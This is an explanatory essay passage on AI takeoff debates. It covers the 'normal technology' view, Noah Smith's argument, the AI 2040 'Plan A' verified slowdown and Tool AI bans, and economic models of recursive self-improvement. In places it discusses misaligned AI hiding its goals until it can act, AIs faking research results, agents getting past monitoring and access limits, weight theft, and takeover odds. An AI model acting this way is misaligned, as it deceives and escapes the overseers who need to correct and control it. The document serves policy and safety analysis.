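All of these arguments face the objection that AI research itself needs little diffusion. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI is its own customer, needs no regulator's approval, and has staff who already know how the product works. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would begin to grow within a year or two, from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands.

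According to the essay *Lab vs. Life*, the two camps differ mainly on whether AI can advance far without lessons from real use. In *AI 2027*, a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think each advance depends on such lessons, so a laboratory can't get far ahead of the world around it. If they are right, slow adoption also slows invention. The argument is weaker in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a laboratory can generate its own lessons because computers can check the answers.

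Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but thinks the term covers very different things. An AI that builds its successor may only be trying thousands of small changes and keeping those that work, which software has done for years, or it may be replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers around the world. He expects AI to improve the speed and efficiency of models first, because those are easy to measure, and creative judgement much later. Even if a laboratory succeeded in building a self-improving AI, he argues, the clinical trials and the reorganisation of firms would still have to happen.

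He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would produce one and a half times as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who estimate a fivefold speed-up for AI research, assume that a company would also change which experiments it ran. Their estimate therefore depends on diffusion too, in this case on how quickly a single company could reorganise itself. A few thousand programmers under one management should adapt faster than a national health service, but nobody knows how much faster.

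The ability of AI agents to work unsupervised for long periods is now less disputed than their originality and judgement. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors objected that the supposedly single instruction given to the agents was thousands of lines long, and that Google had published neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. Their remaining doubts are about originality and judgement, which an AI would need to choose a research programme.

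Kapoor debated the *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland in May 2025, at an event held by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor argued that AI excels at some work and fails at other work, and that industries would need decades to rebuild themselves around it. Lifland granted that this was plausible, but thought it more likely that rapid progress would soon produce an AI remote worker much faster than any person. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China also create special economic zones where industries are free of some of the obstacles Kapoor had in mind.

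Kapoor expected monitoring and checking AI to remain an important human job, but Lifland expected people to do it only briefly, until AI systems became better at monitoring other AIs. If Lifland is right, the ordinary means of control would soon depend on trusting one AI to report on another. Both wanted governments to demand more openness about what models can do and to prepare for sudden job losses.

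Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement isn't central to their disagreement with *AI 2027*, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Narayanan stated the same condition at the start of his 2026 keynote, defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. This is a large concession, since a fast takeoff is such a discontinuity. Past technologies are good evidence about how firms adopt tools, but none of them could do research on its own successor.

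### Smith's case against the debate

In November 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that the intelligence explosion is the wrong thing to debate, even though it would matter enormously if it happened. He had considered evidence on both sides, including work on diminishing returns in AI research by Ramez Naam and by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, but he did not predict a slow transition.

Smith thinks that if an explosion is possible, AI will eventually reach the level that sets it off. Halving the pace of progress would move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt could prevent the explosion. Smith believes frightened governments could slow AI down, but he doesn't believe they could stop it. He also thinks an explosion would immediately outpace human safety research, so a few more years of preparation would do little good.

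He also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than current progress, or even easy to distinguish from it. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, and people don't call that an explosion. He expects that AI, progressing at the current steady rate, will surpass humans in most domains within a fairly small number of years. His argument therefore doesn't support the hope that people will have decades to adjust if there is no explosion.

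Smith's account of adoption also differs from Narayanan's. Smith argues that a technology usually becomes worth using in an industry once it passes some threshold, then raises productivity there very quickly, but only briefly. He gives electrification and computerised machinery as examples. If a technology passes the threshold in different industries at different times, the sudden gains in each could add up to gradual national growth. But a general-purpose AI might pass it in dozens of industries at once.

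Smith's case is weakest where he dismisses the value of extra time. That dismissal depends on the assumption that nothing people do before the threshold can much affect what happens afterwards. If five years of work on weaker systems made a safe outcome even moderately more likely, those years would be very valuable.

### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if models keep improving rapidly. For this reason, they rejected the support of readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, includes a "Plateau" scenario in which a shortage of good training data stalls progress by late 2026 and AI settles into narrow uses. That forecast has fared badly, but its failure doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their view doesn't depend on progress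 slowing.

A laboratory might therefore build a superintelligence, ending the intermediate period, while most offices and hospitals carried on as before. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a system to remain limited by its surroundings. The reply *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies.

The claim that AI's impact will be slow would be seriously weakened if large firms replaced whole departments with AI within two or three years without first redesigning the work, or if regulated professions handed over important decisions that quickly. A rapid rise in reliability would also remove one of the main obstacles to adoption. Another year or two of slow productivity growth would be weak evidence, because it is consistent with both views. In *AI 2027*, for example, most of the acceleration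 happens inside one company.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly and repeatedly beat those teams at either task, that would suggest human performance is further from the limit than they believe. If algorithms started improving ten times as fast while the supply of chips barely grew, that would count against Erdil's view, and a milder speed-up would count partly against it.

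The claim that AI will remain controllable needs separate evidence, because AI could spread slowly and still be hard to contain. That claim is weaker each time an agent gets past monitoring and access limits that competent engineers set up, especially if nobody told the agent to try.

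## The case for making the intermediate period long on purpose

If neither technology nor the economy keeps AI at a controllable level, governments could try to keep it there by agreement. The people who propose this mostly accept the case for a fast takeoff, and they think a takeoff that fast would leave far too little time to learn how to control superintelligence. They therefore want governments to hold AI for several years at a level where people can still stop it.

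The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 subtitled "Plan A". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, wrote it with three colleagues. They present it as a recommendation rather than their best guess about the future, but in the later chapters they predict what would happen if governments adopted the plan.

They chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe, in plausible detail, how they would succeed. Writing the story can reveal a missing step or an unpleasant side effect, but it is little help in judging how likely the plan is to succeed. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues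 its own interests. A day after the scenario was published, Larsen (2026) called in *Plan A* for competing scenarios, because nobody had publicly worked out another plan in nearly as much depth.

### What the delay is for

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo explained why he wants the intermediate period to last years rather than months. A very capable AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers can't wait for the failure to appear before fixing it. He also expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat some training runs with a different design, which would add to the delay. Safety may slow the work even when nothing goes wrong, just as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car.

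Plan A also raises a concern about who would control an obedient superintelligence. It predicts that in a race, a tiny group of people, or even one person, would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months and could use it to take over the world. At a slower pace, dozens of companies in many countries could catch up.

Smith's objection, that a few more years of preparation would do little good, has some force against research by humans alone. Kokotajlo himself thinks even a decade of it probably wouldn't be enough, and he puts his hope in expert-level AI. A billion AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would do 100 billion years of thinking in one calendar year, and he finds it plausible that they could solve the problem within a few years. This works only if the AIs do the research honestly, so people would need to solve part of the problem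 before they could safely delegate the rest.

### Ten years, five of them at expert level

In the post that launched the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing and in 2040 if they act. AI is at expert level only in the second half of those ten years. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, gives the main dates.

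| Years | What happens to AI in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China reach an agreement, and all new training stops for about six months |
| 2030–2035 | Training resumes, and AI improves step by step to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2040 | Governments hold AI at expert level |
| From 2040 | People hand some powers to AI, and a cautious climb to superintelligence begins |

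If the race continues in the scenario, an automated coder arrives in early 2030, AI better than top experts late that year, and superintelligence in early 2031, slightly later than the launch post suggests. The agreement therefore delays expert-level AI by about five years and superintelligence by nine or ten, and lengthens takeoff from a few months to at least five years.

Alexander describes about ten years of expert-level work, but the scenario's chapters cover only five. Those years wouldn't feel slow, because Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, its spread over the next twenty years would change society about as much as the internet did, and the economy in the scenario changes much faster than that.

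### An agreement that doesn't depend on trust

In the story, American leaders want to slow down but fear that China would overtake them if they did so alone. In 2029 the president proposes joint limits, and China accepts. Chinese leaders fear unemployment, unrest and AI that nobody controls. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. By the end of the year most of the world has joined the agreement, and its members call themselves the Consortium. Each country regulates its own companies, but the others can check what those companies are doing.

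Kokotajlo compares this arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact about the details, even if the two governments kept spying on each other. He thinks both countries have a stronger reason to cooperate on AI than they had on nuclear weapons. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions.

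Governments would verify the agreement through hardware, because large data centres are hard to hide, while software can cross a border in seconds. Only a handful of factories make advanced AI chips, and they all depend on one Dutch company for the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. In the scenario, the search for chips already in use starts with declarations from companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of compute based on Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company that owns more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

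About 1% of sales still can't be traced (Alexander puts the share at 1.5%), mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or companies had scrapped the chips. Satellite images help investigators find half of the untraced chips, and governments offer cash and an amnesty to people who hand in the rest. By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

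Even 1% of the total would be enough for a large secret project. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001%, then 1% is 2.8 million. The authors expect the open projects to outgrow it. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, more than 20,000 times as many as the secret project would have.

Companies may keep running their existing models while training is paused, and each side fits the other's data centres with devices that detect new training. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and that later ones would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Alexander estimates that the technology needs another one or two years of development, so someone would have to fund that work before there was an agreement.

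### A ceiling that rises in step

Research restarts in 2030 under a limit on how capable a new AI may be. The United States and China raise the limit together and at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell models below the limit, but regulators slow them down whenever there isn't strong evidence that the next step is safe.

The Consortium prefers AI to improve through larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because officials can switch off a data centre but can't take back a leaked algorithm. But under this approach the world's compute keeps growing. Kokotajlo thinks that if the agreement collapsed, companies might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. The plan therefore calls for countries to respond to a collapse by destroying the data centres built since the agreement,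 so that a new race would start roughly where the old one stopped.

### Research in public

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would also require companies to publish nearly all their AI research. Some data centres would only run finished models for customers, and most of that use would stay private. In the others, companies would train new models and keep logs of their code, experiments and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone could request this material. Outsiders could also buy compute there and experiment on unfinished models, with the same access as the company's own researchers.

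The plan keeps model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret, along with some of the data and settings. To make them harder to steal, it limits all data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in less than twelve days. Alexander says that copying the weights over the network would take decades, which is true only of enormous models, since twenty years at that speed would carry about 630 terabytes. For a trillion-weight model, the plan would also have to rely on other safeguards, such as the public copy of everything that leaves.

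One argument for publication is that it would improve decisions about the ceiling, because the experts who know the latest results now work for the companies that a regulator would need to restrain. Publication would also weaken the motive to race. Many researchers think that current models' reasoning in readable text helps safety, but each company has an incentive to look for methods that would end this, in case a rival finds them first. If every rival could see and copy such a method immediately, companies would have little reason to develop it.

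The price is that secret projects could read the research too. The transparency plan gives rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak:

- About 67% with full publication.
- About 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site and auditors released edited reports.
- About 14% if researchers could neither leave the site nor send information out.

The authors accept the highest figure because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. They say they aren't security experts and would welcome better estimates.

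### The halt and the handover

In the scenario, AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field in 2035, and the Consortium stops raising the limit on AI capabilities. The authors chose this level because they think guarded data centres and constant monitoring could still contain such systems, even if some had bad goals. They don't think superintelligence could be contained by these controls, which are already starting to reach their limits by 2035.

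Researchers first get whatever useful work they can from AIs they don't fully trust, and use that work to make the AIs more reliable. Once researchers are confident the AIs won't fake results, the AIs do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work. In the best case, researchers replace today's AI with a more mathematical design that they can prove is safe. People also have to decide whether AIs should follow government orders, the general will of humanity, or moral truths the AIs find for themselves.

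In the chapter for 2038, alignment has become a science, and in 2039 people begin to trust AIs. These dates are less well supported than the earlier ones, because nobody knows how long the research would take. If the research failed, the plan would allow the halt to continue indefinitely.

In the scenario, people hand what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government to an aligned AI around 2040. Politicians still make day-to-day policy, but the AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them during a coup. Hamamoto reports that people transfer so many institutions and so much equipment that they could no longer shut everything down. The intermediate period therefore ends with the handover, before superintelligence exists. Progress toward superintelligence begins soon afterwards, although Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long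 to be sure it is safe.

### Why the plan doesn't wait longer

The authors' main worry about a longer delay is that the agreement would fall apart. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points to arms control. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the arrangement broke down in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

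Hidden chips also limit how long the intermediate period can last. The team calculates that a secret project using the untraced 1.5% of compute would need somewhat more than a decade to reach its own intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, and a university might eventually be able to train an AI that once needed a city-sized data centre. Inspectors couldn't find every computer capable of this, and stopping the improvement might require authoritarian controls. Alexander expects this problem to become pressing within a few decades. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI could run on one gaming chip, the problem could come much sooner and with little warning.

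Alexander adds that advanced AI could reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so the longer people wait for it, the longer they remain exposed to those dangers. He thinks this argues for a delay of decades, but not centuries. The scenario's main text leaves this consideration out.

These deadlines conflict with the promise that the halt could continue indefinitely. If alignment were still unsolved in 2045, governments would have to choose between relying on AI they didn't trust and keeping an agreement that was becoming easier to evade.

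The durability of an agreement is also why Plan A's proponents chose it over a complete halt to frontier development, which they call Plan S. They are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might even be better, but they expect that it could well collapse within about a decade. By then, alignment researchers would have had only the AI of 2029 to study, so the race would restart with less safety work done than under Plan A.

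### The authors' odds

The six people who wrote Plan A don't expect governments to adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, while Hamamoto reports that five of the six gave a range of 3–15%. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. He told Axios' *First look* that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

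Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if governments carried out Plan A. The authors' individual estimates of the chance that misaligned AI would take over under the plan are higher, at 19–30%, so the figures probably refer to slightly different outcomes.

Lifland compared Plan A with the alternatives, assuming governments or companies attempted each from early 2029. Hamamoto reproduces Lifland's estimates and the range of odds that five of the authors gave each plan.

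| Plan | Time from automated coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI projects | about 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company uses part of its lead for safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
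| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His co-authors agree that it is better but disagree about how much. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 10% if there is a race, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 55%. All the estimates for Plan A lie between 70% and 81%, so Kokotajlo thinks the plan would raise that chance by at least 60 percentage points and Greenblatt by at most 26.

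### Tools instead of experts

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would stop development earlier. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes banning AI that combines autonomy, generality and high capability. AI with only one of these properties, such as a small language model (general) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (highly capable), poses the fewest problems. Systems with two would need careful management. The ban would still allow what Aguirre calls Tool AI, which includes systems that far surpass people at a single task and general systems that answer questions without acting on their own.

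If a tool did act alone, its developer would have to guarantee limits on what it could do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, which engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a person can always switch a given AI off. So far, such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

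Governments would enforce the ban partly through caps on compute and security features built into chips. Aguirre sets no end date, because the ban would last until people could build more powerful AI with guaranteed safety. He accepts that this would delay some medical cures, but argues that almost everyone would still be alive to benefit after a wait, whereas a disaster caused by rushing could be irreversible.

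In Plan A, billions of AIs with all three properties work on alignment from 2035. Aguirre would ban such systems and give human scientists better tools instead. Nobody would then have to trust AI with research on its own safety, but if Kokotajlo is right about the pace of human research, the wait would probably exceed a decade. The ban would also affect more products now than when Aguirre proposed it. He wrote then that people were deeply involved in what most AI systems did. Companies have since built agents that work alone for long periods, and some may already come close to having all three properties.

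### Shorter delays and first commitments

Employees of AI companies have also asked for a slowdown. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for a slowdown of a year or two.

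Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate globally, according to the news agency ANI's September 2026 report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Companies could begin without waiting for a treaty, and a short slowdown would give an agreement less time to weaken. But if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in early 2031, a two-year delay would move it only to 2033. Kokotajlo thinks the safety work will probably take more than a year, and he isn't sure that even a decade would be enough.

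Anthropic has committed to the first of Amodei's steps, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could check whether it was keeping to a limit, but having them there doesn't set a limit.

Plan A's authors now think it may be better to start with American law and seek an international agreement afterwards. They argue that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer leaked algorithms to copy. In August 2026 they suggested several possible rules, which they described as tentative:

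- A temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally.
- A requirement to spend, for example, at least 70% of compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research.
- A ban on automating AI research with the newest models, for example those that finished training less than nine months earlier.
- A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would enforce.

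The second rule would leave only 5% of compute for everything else, including developing new models. Kokotajlo has proposed looser limits elsewhere. In the podcast he suggested allowing 20% for research and development. On 30 September he told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend around half their compute on it, and recommended cutting this to about 10%.

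## When AI research can accelerate itself

Rules that restrict automated AI research matter most if AI progress would otherwise speed itself up. AI has helped engineers improve AI for years without causing an intelligence explosion, so a feedback loop alone isn't enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues worked out how strong the loop would have to be. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his eight co-authors are economists at American universities.

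### How the loop works

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach the same capability. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

In the simplest version, people do all the research. How much they add to A each month depends on the number of researchers and the current level of A. A higher level helps because new methods build on old ones, but it also means researchers have already found the easiest improvements.

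An elasticity measures the balance between these two effects. If a 1% higher A raises the monthly improvement by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3. The improvement then shrinks as a percentage of A, so a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below 1, and they have needed more and more researchers to maintain a steady pace.

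AI adds a second path. Higher efficiency produces more capable AI from the same training compute, and more capable AI does more of the research. The strength of this path is the product of its two steps, and adding it to the direct effect gives the total elasticity, E:

E = (effect of A on research) + (effect of A on capability) × (effect of capability on research)

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, and a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable. If each 1% gain in capability adds 0.15% to the monthly improvement, E is 0.3 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.6. If each 1% gain adds 0.6% instead, E is 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.5. Progress keeps speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs only if E is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

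### Below, at and above 1

If staff, compute and E stay constant, A increases by kA^E per month, where k is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, kA^(E − 1). Each time A doubles, growth becomes 2^(E − 1) times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the last. The table gives examples in which the first doubling takes six months.

| E | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
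|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 months | 7.9 months | 10.4 months | 23 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 20 months |

If E is below 1, progress continues but slows. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and a slight change in E would make it slow down or speed up. Above 1, growth is singular, meaning each doubling is shorter than the last and even infinitely many would take a finite time. With E at 1.5, that total is only 20.5 months. The central estimate from Chan and colleagues, in which each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, corresponds to an E of about 1.4.

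Recent steady progress is compatible with an E below 1, because AI companies have kept adding people and chips. A takeoff could be fast even with E below 1 if automation sped up research enough at the start. If automation immediately made research ten times as productive, the first doubling in the top row would take 18 days instead of six months. All ten doublings would take about 28 months, even though each would take longer than the last.

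Conversely, self-sustaining acceleration can be slow. With E at 1.05, ten doublings would take more than four years. The threshold determines whether progress would speed up without outside help, but the length of a takeoff also depends on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research and how far there is to go.

### An estimate for 2026

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote it as a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1.

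The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort that produced it. By one estimate, efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff and computing power have also grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

The second number is how much efficiency raises capability, which they measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

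The third is the effect of capability on research effort. They had almost no data on this, so they calculated how large it would need to be. With a return of 1, research effort must double whenever efficiency doubles, just to keep the pace steady. A gain of 4.5 ECI points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

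They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required research productivity to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

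Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a survey in which staff judged their own productivity, and it concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used for the 16-point gap. It also covers only people's work, and research needs compute too, so total research effort probably rose by less. This suggests that the loop was further below the threshold than 9% implies.

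But the threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast efficiency grows, which is poorly measured. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, so an estimate of 9% would exceed it. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 18%, and the same estimate would fall short.

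The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each additional point has probably been rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models could do almost none of the work. The estimate is reasonable evidence that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but it gives little reason to expect this to remain true.

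### If AI did all the research

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth considered a later stage, in which AI does all AI research. Their argument for a software-only explosion relies on the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on a fixed stock of chips, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. Under full automation, r and E cross 1 at the same point, although they generally differ elsewhere.

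Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this range with later work by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and an earlier study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho.

| Field | Researchers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 |
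| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, and for language models, the most relevant field, the entire range is above 1. This makes a software-only explosion plausible, but most of the ranges include values at which progress would fade. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, so software alone might achieve less.

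AI research may not need to be fully automated before it accelerates. Davidson and three economists found in 2026 that an explosion could begin while some tasks still needed people, provided AI took over the rest of software and hardware research quickly enough.

### Better workers and more of them

Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI objects to the simplifying assumption in most of these models that enough weak researchers are equal to one excellent researcher. This implies, implausibly in his view, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

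He separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

If only efficiency improves, companies can run more and more AI workers, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed number of AI workers has to cover all of it.

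Tadepalli estimated a return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to exceed 1. For efficiency, he combined four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling, and got 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms. He divided this by the growth of research staff, 0.86, to get a return of 1.07.

Tadepalli had to estimate the return on capability less directly, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. He used METR's time horizons, assuming that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimated from the lengths of METR's 96 timed tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from additional compute, he got a return of 3.45.

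Both central estimates pass the test, the efficiency estimate only barely. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from the ranges that published studies support, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and come from the past. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the combinations, so he considers it the more likely obstacle.

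The capability estimate may be too favourable. METR chose its tasks to test AI models, so the mix of task lengths may not match how AI researchers spend their time. Tadepalli also used the 50% time horizon, which is a generous standard for automation. He replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate, and his calculation uses only the rate. But the trend wouldn't capture work that AI can't do for reasons other than length, such as choosing a research direction.

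Studies also differ more on efficiency than on any other input. One that measured the falling price of running open models implies that algorithms became 3.2 times as efficient each year, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8. Another implies a gain of less than 10% a year, because it counts only improvements that help models of every size. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

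Tadepalli's result is consistent with the estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's strength in the recent past, when people still did much of the research. Tadepalli asked whether the loop would eventually accelerate if past rates of return continued. The loop could be too weak today and still become strong enough later.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

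Tadepalli counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. This omission matters because a million AI researchers would quickly think of more experiments than any data centre could run. A larger workforce will keep producing gains if careful thought can replace most of those experiments, but otherwise it will end up waiting for chips to run them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the result. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

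Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had already tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, this would suggest that compute can replace labour, and therefore that labour can replace compute.

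Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then accounted for the growth of the models themselves, because a test on a small model that was useful in 2016 may be of little use for understanding a model thousands of times larger. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

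With an elasticity of 2.58, a software-only explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough, but with an elasticity near zero, it would happen only if ideas got easier to find as research advanced. In that case, human researchers alone could already have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024, which would leave about nine times as much for experiments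 as for training. The definitions differ, but such a large gap makes it hard to trust that the ratio stayed constant.

With an elasticity below 1 and a fixed supply of chips, progress would eventually hit a limit, but perhaps only after a takeoff was over. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important. In the standard formula that Whitfill and Wu used, unlimited labour could then only double the total research effort if the elasticity were 0.5, but could raise it 512-fold if the elasticity were 0.9.

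AI researchers might also need fewer large experiments. Researchers already use small training runs to predict the results of large ones, and AI could get better at this than people are. Whitfill and Wu assumed that this skill stays constant.

An AI company could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning more researchers to some teams and more compute to others, then comparing what they produced. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Cunningham and colleagues propose both methods.

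### Ceilings and narrow skills

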